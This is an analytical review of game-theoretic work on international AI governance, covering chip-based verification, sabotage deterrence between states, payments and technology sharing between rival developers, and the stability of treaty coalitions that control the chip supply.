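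*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building verification into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that could prove what the chip had done or limit what it could do. A country could then show that its chips had not trained a forbidden model.

Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't built in a secret way around the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the countries design it together and justify each choice. If they can't do that, everything could pass through two processors, one made by each side, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Each side could also make its own protective enclosure, with one placed inside the other.

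Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in every thousand and a country slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63 percent chance that they tested at least one of them. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be under 10 percent. These figures assume that the test detects compromised devices. Sampling is therefore most useful against a large secret training program, which needs many chips, and less useful against a country smuggling a finished model out of the system, which might require compromising only one device.

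A government could also claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". One remedy is to design chips to stop working without a licence, and to deny licences to the missing ones. Whoever issued the licences would have considerable power over ordinary users. Older chips without the device would need separate controls, and national intelligence agencies would still have to look for hidden stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would escape control, but they expect the system to govern the most powerful models.

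Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement would probably be more stable if chips reported forbidden work than if they refused to do it. If one side cheats under a reporting agreement, the other can leave at once. If the chips enforce the rules, a side that finds a way around them can do the forbidden work while the honest side still needs time to unlock its own chips. Refusal would be better if breaking the rules for a few hours could win the race, but Aarne and Petrie don't find that plausible at present.

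They also estimate how fast detection would have to be. They give mutual restraint a value of 1, winning the race a value U, and both losing and a catastrophe a value of 0. Cheating is then unattractive if

U × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheat's chance of winning) < 1

where the cheat's chance of winning assumes that no catastrophe happens. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a country will cheat only if it expects to win with a probability above 74 percent. Very fast detection would keep that probability close to 50 percent, so the agreement has some slack. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56 percent, and even a small head start would make cheating attractive. A 33 percent chance of catastrophe would bring it back to about 75 percent. Unlike Gan, they charge nothing for the monitoring.

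Much of this is still at the planning stage. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie expected the first devices to be improvised, and warned that commercial security designs would often be too weak for agreements between states. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In November, Gan still left open how well declarations, training records and inspections would work for AI.

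The most useful missing figure is the rate at which a real inspection system would find a hidden program. Gan's *m* doesn't describe any particular set of inspectors, and Aarne and Petrie assume the cheat's chance of winning instead of deriving it from the performance of their devices. Without such figures, a government can't tell whether a proposed system would detect a breach within the window, or what it would cost.

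### What inspection gives away

Countries might reject a system meant to protect them even if it worked perfectly. Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), according to Gan, that the transparency needed to show compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Two rivals might both want limits and be able to verify them, but still refuse an agreement because of what the inspectors would learn.

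Monitoring an agreement can expose AI developers' secrets. An auditor who knows enough about a training run to judge whether it breaks the rules may also learn how the developer trains its models. An enemy could use a full list of data centres to choose targets.

Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources spent on inspection, so the loss of secrecy would be an additional cost. If that loss doubled the total cost, the agreement in his example could never start. A leak from the leader could also help the laggard catch up sooner, which would shorten the response window and require more monitoring.

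The hardware devices might reduce this conflict, because a country could in principle prove that it had kept the rules without showing its code. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip's owner would always know what it was proving and could refuse a request. But a refusal would look much the same whether the country was protecting a military secret or hiding a breach. The devices also can't prove that a country has no other chips, so someone would still have to search places that the country would rather keep closed.

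Competing companies could give an embedded evaluator access that they would never give each other. The evaluator could tell a rival that a firm was keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how the firm's models worked. The rival would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, because it couldn't examine the evidence itself.

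## Penalties and payments between the parties

A party that discovers a breach can attack the offender's program as well as restart its own. A party can also pay a rival in advance to stay out of the race. Attacks and payments can both change the payoffs without any authority above the parties, but only if the threat to attack or the promise to pay is credible.

### The threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

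Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. The threat is supposed to produce restraint in four steps:

1. Each state watches the other's AI projects, at first through espionage.
2. It makes known which activities it would treat as a threat to its survival. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.
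3. If the rival goes ahead, the state responds with increasingly severe sabotage, from covert tampering to open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres.
4. A rival that expects this stays away from the activity or negotiates.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could carry out such attacks. Frontier AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

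Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare deterring AI projects through sabotage with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, easy to trace, and almost certain to bring devastating retaliation. They think AI deterrence lacks some of these features and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a state would use sabotage to stop a project before it succeeded. The risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could tell who was responsible.

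### How often sabotage must succeed

Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which makes the offender suffer in some other way. *Refining MAIM*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as its author's personal view, classifies wrecking a training run as denial and attacking a country's power grid because of its AI program as punishment.

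Gan does not model sabotage, but his payoffs can show how effective each kind of threat must be to deter cheating. Suppose A discovers B's secret program too late to catch up by racing, and can only sabotage it or do nothing. If the sabotage fails, B gets 3.2. If it works, assume both sides return to mutual restraint. B then gets 1.9, because it has spent 0.6 more on development than a pause would have cost. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to B, so B does better to keep it only if the sabotage has at least a 54 percent chance of working.

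If a successful attack also did B another 1.0 of damage, a 30 percent chance of success would be enough. Punishment can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage, but it also gives B more reason to strike back.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a believable threat might not deter a state from pursuing its program. A state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed, so it may as well try. In the example, B risks only the 0.6 it spent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would also have to pay for protection against sabotage, which leaves less for research. They add that if it continued despite several warnings, its intentions would be plain, and other states could justify stronger measures.

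The MIRI essay argues that sabotage probably can't do more than cause delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games the author had seen, admittedly a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

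Delay might still be enough to protect an agreement, because the honest side mainly needs time. In the earlier example where half of China's progress comes from copying, China overtakes a paused United States after 8.3 months, while the United States needs ten months to find the breach and restart. Sabotage that delayed China by two months would let the United States restart while still ahead. Such sabotage would do much less to stop a country that was openly racing.

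### Where to draw the line

Fully automated AI research is a late point to intervene. The MIRI essay warns that it might lead to a decisive advantage before a rival could respond. Companies are also automating their research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when anyone crosses the line. A state could keep taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Those steps are also hard to see from abroad, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But the MIRI essay points out that this is circular, because a state needs to see violations before it can threaten to punish them. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until the rival let inspectors in, although the rival would have good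 reason to resist such blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that, under most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

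Vagueness matters less in that case than it would with AI, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down. Governments can barely see AI research, so an unclear line around it leaves much more room for mistakes. Rehman and colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. That is a fair answer to the charge that they created the danger, but it doesn't show that announcing threats would reduce it.

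The MIRI essay would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because both are easier to see and disrupt. This would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether a state would carry out the attack

In the example above, A gets 0.6 if it does nothing about B's program and 2.5 if it restores mutual restraint. If sabotage works 54 percent of the time, attacking is worth about 1.0 more to A than doing nothing, before subtracting for the risk of war and other harm. A will attack only if it considers that risk and harm smaller than the gain.

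Wildeford and Delaney think the risk of retaliation could easily be too high for China to sabotage American AI projects. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. The United States could deter sabotage further by promising massive retaliation for any attempt and by protecting and concealing its projects. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines.

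They also doubt that governments will see superintelligence as a route to world domination, because countries might stay close in capability, steal each other's models, or keep nuclear forces that AI can't disable. A reply defending the proposal, posted under their article, accepts that a small, stable gap would give states less reason to attack. But if AI research sped up sharply, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability.

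### How long the threat would last

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that for sabotage to remain possible, AI projects must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other private groups, but open enough for rival governments to follow their progress and damage them. It adds that governments may be too slow to develop the methods they would need.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that technical change could rule out the milder forms of sabotage. Better AI surveillance, for instance, could make covert operations much harder. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. They still regard deterrence as promising because it slows both sides down, whereas a race pushes both to go faster.

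Hendrycks and Khoja intend their arrangement to last only some years, until states can move to one based on verification. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as an escalation. A government would find this advice hard to follow, since the same protection would keep out spies and thieves.

The treaty in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, by contrast, relies on inspection from the start. In *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this but does not predict that it will happen.

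Such a treaty still has to deter breaches, and sabotage could be one of its penalties. Inspectors would provide clear evidence of a breach, which a state relying on espionage lacks. The penalty would be most useful early in a pause, when a race may still be so dangerous that a threat to resume it isn't believable.

Researchers at RAND prefer to make an attack unnecessary. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If a country could withstand losing the race, its rival would gain less by winning. T would fall and S would rise without anyone threatening an attack.

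### Penalties between companies

Companies can't lawfully sabotage each other, but one might slow a careless rival by withholding computing power or other services. Han, Pereira and colleagues study such penalties in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), using evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

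In the model, a careless developer moves *s* times as fast as a careful one, but has a chance *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Two equally fast developers share the prize on average, while a careless one beats a careful one. If the prize is large enough to ignore everything else, the first developer's earnings per unit of time are in these proportions:

| | Second is careful | Second is careless |
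|---|---|---|
| **First is careful** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **First is careless** | *s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*)/2 |

Two careful developers earn more than two careless ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But in a population split evenly between the two kinds, careful developers earn more than careless ones only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If carelessness makes a developer 50 percent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When *p* is between the two thresholds, carelessness tends to spread even though everyone would earn more if all developers were careful.

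A penalty can help in that range. A careful developer gives up some of its own speed to slow a careless rival, and if the rival loses enough speed, carelessness is no longer its better choice. When the risk is below 33 percent, the same penalty holds back development that would have earned the developers more on average, even after counting the disasters. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

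*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022) suggests penalizing only developers who promise to be careful and then break the promise. Making the promise is voluntary, so when speed is worth the risk, developers can decline and go ahead without being punished.

This is a good reason to attach penalties to particular promises, but the percentages should be treated with caution. They are based only on developers' earnings, so if a disaster would also harm the public, penalties would be justified at a lower risk. There are also few frontier companies, and their managers try to foresee what rivals will do. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) criticises an earlier model by Han and colleagues for relying on natural selection to weed out unsafe developers instead of modelling their strategic choices.

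A company that punishes an offender also bears the burden, while every careful company benefits, so each would rather leave the punishment to another. If several companies agreed to stop dealing with an offender, competition law might block the agreement, as it might block a joint slowdown.

### Why a paid rival may return to the race

A leader could instead pay the laggard to stop. Stafford and Trager show why this can fail even when the leader is willing to pay more than the laggard wants.

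If the leader pays the laggard a single large sum to stop racing, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, so the laggard's threat to resume the race gets weaker every year. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it wouldn't race even without being paid, and the leader can stop paying.

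Suppose a laggard is four discoveries behind and would give up if it fell seven behind. The leader makes one discovery a year, so it has no reason to pay the laggard after the third year. The laggard knows this, and near the end of the third year it may prefer its remaining chance of winning to one last payment. If the leader expects the laggard to resume racing then, it won't make that payment. The second year's payment then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it, so the agreement can unravel back to its first day.

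An agreement based on cash payments doesn't always unravel. If discoveries are rare and unpredictable, a laggard close to giving up may still expect many more payments. Stafford and Trager find cases in which cash works and sharing technology does not. Cash is most likely to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is probably far away.

### Paying with technology

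Under Stafford and Trager's proposal, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader shares one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can return to the race with as good a chance as it had at the beginning. The leader knows this, so it has a continuing reason to share.

The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. The leader can be sure of reaching the decisive breakthrough first, and then it stops sharing. Both also face fewer accidents, because in the model only new discoveries cause them, and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tried.

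If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing, so the bargain holds only if both would do worse in the race. A laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning, so it wants to keep racing. If it is far behind, it is unlikely to win, and the leader has little reason to buy it off.

In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses the bargain. Both sides accept if the gap is two discoveries, and the leader prefers to race if it is three or more.

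The middle range appears only under some conditions. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard drops out without a bargain, so a large gap is enough to prevent a race. If accidents are very damaging, the leader may keep sharing with a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting. If ordinary discoveries are extremely valuable, both sides race regardless of the gap.

Raising the stakes of the final breakthrough can make it easier to reach a bargain in which the leader shares its technology and the laggard lets it win. When the stakes are low, even a close laggard would accept this bargain, but the leader doesn't fear losing enough to offer it. Higher stakes make the leader willing to share with a close rival. They also make the laggard more eager to win, but a laggard far enough behind always prefers the bargain, and if the stakes are high enough, the leader will still share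 with a rival that far behind.

The bargain can also hold without full inspection. A laggard that does secret research risks an accident that would expose it, and it already receives technology for free, so cheating may not be worth the risk. If the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, the leader can share on a fixed schedule instead. That version is more likely to break down, because a leader that has a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share and appear to be cheating.

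The model is preliminary, and some of its results come from numerical calculations for chosen inputs. In practice, it is also hard to decide what technology to share with the laggard, because whatever keeps it close enough to threaten a race also keeps it close to the dangerous breakthrough. This matters particularly for AI because, as the MIRI essay notes, progress at the frontier tends to be general. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research.

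### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical example. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and members agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and helps countries run nuclear facilities safely.

The negotiations fit the argument fairly well. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Many other countries objected to a permanent division between those that could have the bomb and those that could not. In 1958, American intelligence had judged several of these countries capable of building a weapon within ten years. From 1967 onward, the superpowers revised the treaty, adding guarantees of access to civilian technology, and the UN General Assembly approved it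 in 1968.

*The IAEA Solution* interprets this as a result of how close countries were to having the bomb. Some were close enough for the superpowers to offer them something, but most were far enough away to accept it. Civilian nuclear programs also left many of them able to build a bomb later if they changed their minds. A 2004 UN report found that at least 40 states had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice if the treaty's constraints no longer applied.

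It is less clear that access to nuclear technology kept them from building nuclear weapons. Only nine states have such weapons, far fewer than people feared in the early 1960s, but many others may have held back because allies promised to defend them. Swango, whose 2014 study Stafford and Trager discuss, denies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded technology for restraint. He notes that the United States had not committed itself to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and was willing to share technology with some countries outside it.

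After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require countries to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving nuclear assistance. Gibbons (2020) finds that the prospect of this assistance persuaded some states to join.

Civilian nuclear assistance may also have helped spread nuclear weapons. Some studies find that countries that received it were more likely to seek and eventually acquire them, although one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons program. The history is good evidence that countries will demand something in return for giving up a powerful technology, but weaker evidence that sharing technology makes them keep their promise.

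The nuclear case also differs from AI in that the leading states already had the weapon when they made the treaty, so nobody was promising to share the gains from a race that was still undecided.

### Sharing the winner's profits

Rivals could also agree in advance that whoever wins will share the prize. Under the best-known proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), an AI company would promise to donate a significant part of its profits to benefit humanity as a whole if those profits ever became so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them.

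Gan's payoffs can show how this might affect a race. Suppose a side that advances alone has to give up a quarter of the value of controlling the technology. The payoffs for mutual restraint (2.5) and a mutual race (1.0) stay the same, and the other two change as follows:

| What happens to the quarter | Advancing alone | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps it | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| It goes to people outside the race | 2.4 | 0.6 |
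| It goes to the rival | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Giving the money to outsiders makes advancing alone slightly worse than mutual restraint, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the money goes to the rival, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. The original proposal is closer to paying outsiders (the middle row), since a rival company would receive little of a donation to humanity.

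These payoffs assume that the winner pays. By the time payment is due, the winner already has what it wanted and its rivals can no longer threaten to catch up, so it has little reason to pay. Cash payments to a laggard fail for the same reason, though in that case the leader owes the whole amount after the race is over.

O'Keefe and colleagues intend the clause to be a legal commitment, so a court could order a company to pay. That may be enough when profits are large but not extraordinary. But a company that earned a noticeable share of the world's income might move its profits abroad, lobby to change the law, or become too important for its government to confront. Companies could reduce the problem by giving each other shares before any of them had won, but those shares would also be worth little if courts couldn't protect them.

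Two governments couldn't rely on a court to enforce payments between them. If the winner of their AI race gained the military dominance that Hendrycks and Khoja fear, the loser would have no way to collect.

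## Who joins and who stays outside

If an agreement has only two parties, neither can leave without ending it. With more parties, one can stay outside and still benefit from the safety the others create by holding back. Economists have mostly studied this problem in pollution treaties. No third party can enforce these treaties, as Barrett (1994) points out in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*.

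### When a group is stable

The usual test comes from a study of cartels, *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

Economists who apply the test to treaties assume that countries first decide whether to join, and that members then do what is best for them as a group while each outsider does what is best for itself. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studies a simple version in which every payoff rises linearly with the number of parties that cooperate.

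Suppose ten identical developers each decide whether to take a precaution. A developer that takes it gives up 2.5, and each of the ten, including that developer, gains 1. Taking the precaution therefore leaves a developer 1.5 worse off, whatever the others do. But if all ten take it, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

If a group of *k* developers takes the precaution, each member gets *k* − 2.5 and each outsider gets *k*. One or two developers would lose by doing this, so the smallest group worth forming has three members, who get 0.5 each. This group is stable:

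- If a member leaves, the other two would get −0.5 each by continuing, so they give up. The one that left gets 0 instead of 0.5.
- If an outsider joins, it gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 instead of 3.

No group larger than three is stable. If one of ten members leaves, the other nine still do better by continuing, so the one that left gets 9 instead of 7.5. The stable group of three produces a total benefit of 22.5 out of a possible 75, and the seven outsiders get 21 of that 22.5. d'Aspremont and colleagues quote the economist George Stigler, who noticed the same problem with mergers and wrote that their promoters get "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

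### Why large gains go with small groups

Changing the cost of the precaution changes the size of the stable group:

| Cost of the precaution | What each gets if all ten take it | Size of the stable group | Share of the possible benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 30% |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 60% |
| 8.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 90% |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 100% |

A member stays only if its departure would make the others give up, and they will give up only if the precaution was barely worth taking. When cooperation is very valuable, the others carry on, so a member can leave and still benefit from their precautions. Barrett concludes that some 200 countries could all keep a self-enforcing treaty only if they gained little from it.

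Meeting repeatedly doesn't solve this problem, even if the parties are very patient. Suppose one of ten developers cheats, and the agreement requires the other nine to stop taking the precaution while the offender makes amends by taking it alone. Each of the nine would get 1 by punishing the offender and 7.5 by forgiving it, so they forgive it. With only three developers, the other two would each get 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving, so they would punish. Barrett finds that this limit on group size is the same as the one from the membership test if the cost of taking part doesn't depend on how many others do, as in this example.

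In these membership models, "self-enforcing" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere. It refers only to whether members stay and doesn't explain why they do what they promised, as McEvoy and Stranlund note in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (2006). Barrett argues that a group that can deter departures can also deter cheating, because the worst a member can do is behave as if it had left. This works when everyone can see what the members do. Unlike a departure, however, a training run can be kept secret, so an AI agreement would still need inspectors.

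Real treaties are larger than the theory suggests. The average environmental agreement has 25 countries, according to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. This is weak evidence against the theory, because many of these treaties may require little of their members. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, a literature review by Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), describes a model of unequal countries in which large groups are stable only if they include members that contribute little to the common good. Likewise, an AI agreement with many signatories would mean little if the leading developers were missing.

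An agreement can attract more members by requiring less of each one. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021), members cooperate only partly, and the group can become large. But large agreements that require little of each member end sooner than small ones that require more.

### What members expect after a departure

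The test assumes that nobody else leaves after the first departure. But if one member of a group of ten left, others might follow, and a member that foresaw this might decide to stay. Grabisch and colleagues compare several assumptions about what happens next. They give these results in the ten-party example:

| After one member leaves, the others | Stable group sizes |
|---|---|
| Carry on if that still benefits them | 3 |
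| Keep leaving until the group reaches a stable size | 3, 6 and 9 |
| All give up | Any size from 3 to 10 |

In the middle row, a member of a group of six gets 3.5. If it left, the remaining group of five would be unstable and shrink to three, and the member that left would get 3, so it stays. A member of a group of seven gets 4.5. It expects the other six to stay together if it leaves, which would give it 6, so it leaves.

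Whether a group of nine is stable therefore depends on what each member expects the other eight to do if it leaves. Members would have the strongest reason to stay if they expected the whole agreement to collapse after a departure, but this is hard to believe in the example. If one of ten leaves, the other nine can still get 6.5 each by continuing, and would get nothing by giving up.

### Pledges that wait for the others

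A treaty can include a minimum-participation clause, under which it takes effect only when a certain number of parties have joined. If the number is ten, a developer that refuses gets 0 instead of 7.5. Signing is also safe, because if anyone else refuses, the treaty doesn't take effect and nobody has to take the precaution. All ten therefore have a reason to sign.

If one party refuses to sign, the other nine can sign a new treaty that requires only nine members and get 6.5 each. A party that expects them to do this will refuse, because it then gets 9. The clause works only if the parties can't easily rewrite it, or if a new negotiation would take so long that the holdout would suffer too.

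A developer can put the same kind of condition in its own promise by pledging to stop if all the others stop. The heads of some AI companies have said something close to this. The pledge requires nothing while any rival continues, so the developer won't be the only one to hold back. If the others do stop, the developer has to take the precaution too and give up the chance to be the only one that continues, so it gets 7.5 instead of 9. A company that thinks its rivals will never all stop can therefore make the pledge without expecting to give anything up.

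Such a pledge is most useful when a single careless developer can ruin everyone's efforts. Suppose each of the ten developers gets a benefit of 10 if all take the precaution, and no benefit if even one does not. No developer can gain by staying outside any more, because that would destroy the benefit. But a developer that takes the precaution unconditionally may lose 2.5. If it thinks the other nine will each independently take the precaution with the same probability, that probability must be at least 86 percent for the precaution to be worthwhile. With only one other developer, 25 percent would be enough. A conditional pledge removes this risk, since a developer that makes one takes the precaution only if everyone else does.

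The condition also lets any one party release all the others from their pledges. The developer least worried about the danger then decides for everyone, and a new company could end the agreement by starting up. Pledges that name particular rivals, or set a capability level below which a company doesn't count, would avoid some of these problems. If every developer waits for the others to stop first, nobody stops, so they would need a common starting date or an assessor they all trust to announce that the condition has been met.

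A conditional pledge still depends on each developer keeping its word. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that each promise to match some of the other's emission cuts. The promises work if they are binding, but if both countries can go back on them, they are "cheap talk" and emissions return to their original level. A conditional pledge between AI developers would likewise fail in a one-time prisoner's dilemma, but it could be enough in an assurance game.

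### Making it expensive to stay out

In the first ten-party example, a developer that leaves any group of more than three gains 1.5, because it saves 2.5 but loses the benefit of 1 it had produced for itself. A penalty of more than 1.5 for staying outside would therefore be enough to keep all ten in.

One possible penalty is a charge for leaving, which Grabisch and colleagues find can make a larger group stable. They mention that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and that the United States left the Paris Agreement. But such a charge doesn't penalize countries for staying out, and might even make them more reluctant to join.

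Payments between members don't help when the members are identical. In a group of ten, each member wants 1.5 more than it gets, so none has money to spare for the others. Payments from outsiders could keep a smaller group together, but each outsider would rather let other outsiders pay.

Refusing to trade with outsiders can work better, because the penalty grows with the group. If each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4, an outsider facing three members gets 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. With five members, it gets 3 by staying out and 3.5 by joining. Once five have joined, no member wants to leave and every outsider wants to join, so the group grows to include all ten. But a group of three is still stable, so the parties need a way to get from three to five. A clause that puts the agreement into effect only once five have joined could help, because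 nobody would have to go first.

The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer by phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. Twenty-four countries negotiated it, and every UN member later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries stopped using CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world by 2010.

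The Montreal Protocol restricts trade between members and outsiders. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that this also prevented manufacturers from moving to a country outside the agreement and selling back to members. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of the protocol's success to the threat of these restrictions. Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol was similar in several ways but had no such penalty for outsiders.

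But other things also made the ozone problem easier to solve. Reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available, scientists agreed on the cause, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the benefits would have justified some influential countries in acting alone. In the ten-party example, this would mean a cost below 1, so each developer would take the precaution even if nobody else did. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade restrictions can bring in reluctant countries once the major ones have joined, but weaker evidence that they could keep a group together when every member is tempted to leave.

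### A coalition that controls the chips

MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues in a LessWrong post that an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence could work without every country joining, as long as its members controlled the supply of advanced chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the full proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition, which would also need countries that control parts of the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

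Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

Outsiders would get neither advanced chips nor the machines to make them. MIRI thinks this is feasible because so few companies can do the work. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC makes almost all of them in a few plants in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for etching them. Members would also check what customers did with rented computing power, so an outsider couldn't use a data centre in a member country instead. Chips that outsiders already had would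 gradually wear out.

Countries that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's computing power, and poorer ones would get technical help. Those that stayed out could face bans on exporting AI services to members, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in CFCs. AI may suit this approach better than climate change does, because a coalition can deny outsiders chips but can't stop them from benefiting from a healthier climate.

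The plan also reduces the number of countries that have to be persuaded. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the most advanced AI hardware. But chip controls would do much less to hold the United States and China to their promises to each other. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement requires a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and help ensure that it can't go on to build superintelligence. The other members might be able to force a small country to comply, but a superpower that had decided to race would have little reason to comply. Keeping it in the agreement would therefore still depend on detecting a breach and responding in time.

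The suppliers might also be tempted to sell to outsiders, since each would lose sales by refusing, while everyone would benefit from the safety. The embargo therefore has its own free-rider problem. MIRI acknowledges a related problem, that watching outsiders is expensive, which may discourage countries from joining early, when there are few members to share the expense.

Governments have started to cooperate on the supply chain, though not to slow AI down. In December 2025 the US-led Pax Silica agreement included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and Israel, according to Fortune (2025). The Netherlands had joined the early discussions but had not signed. China, whose participation MIRI's plan depends on, was not a member.

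Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have suggested starting with a coalition of middle powers, without the superpowers. It would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's population and economic output. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the two organisations' paper an honest account of what this would take, but sees no way that the United States would let another country dictate its AI policy. His objection is strong because the coalition would begin without the countries that have the most chips and the leading developers.

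### Smugglers, open models and new companies

China would have less reason to smuggle chips if it joined the coalition, but an outsider could still get chips by the same methods. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so the coalition would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones.

A rough calculation supports them. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, the 16 chips anyone could keep unmonitored would need four years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. But 10,000 missing chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in less than eight months.

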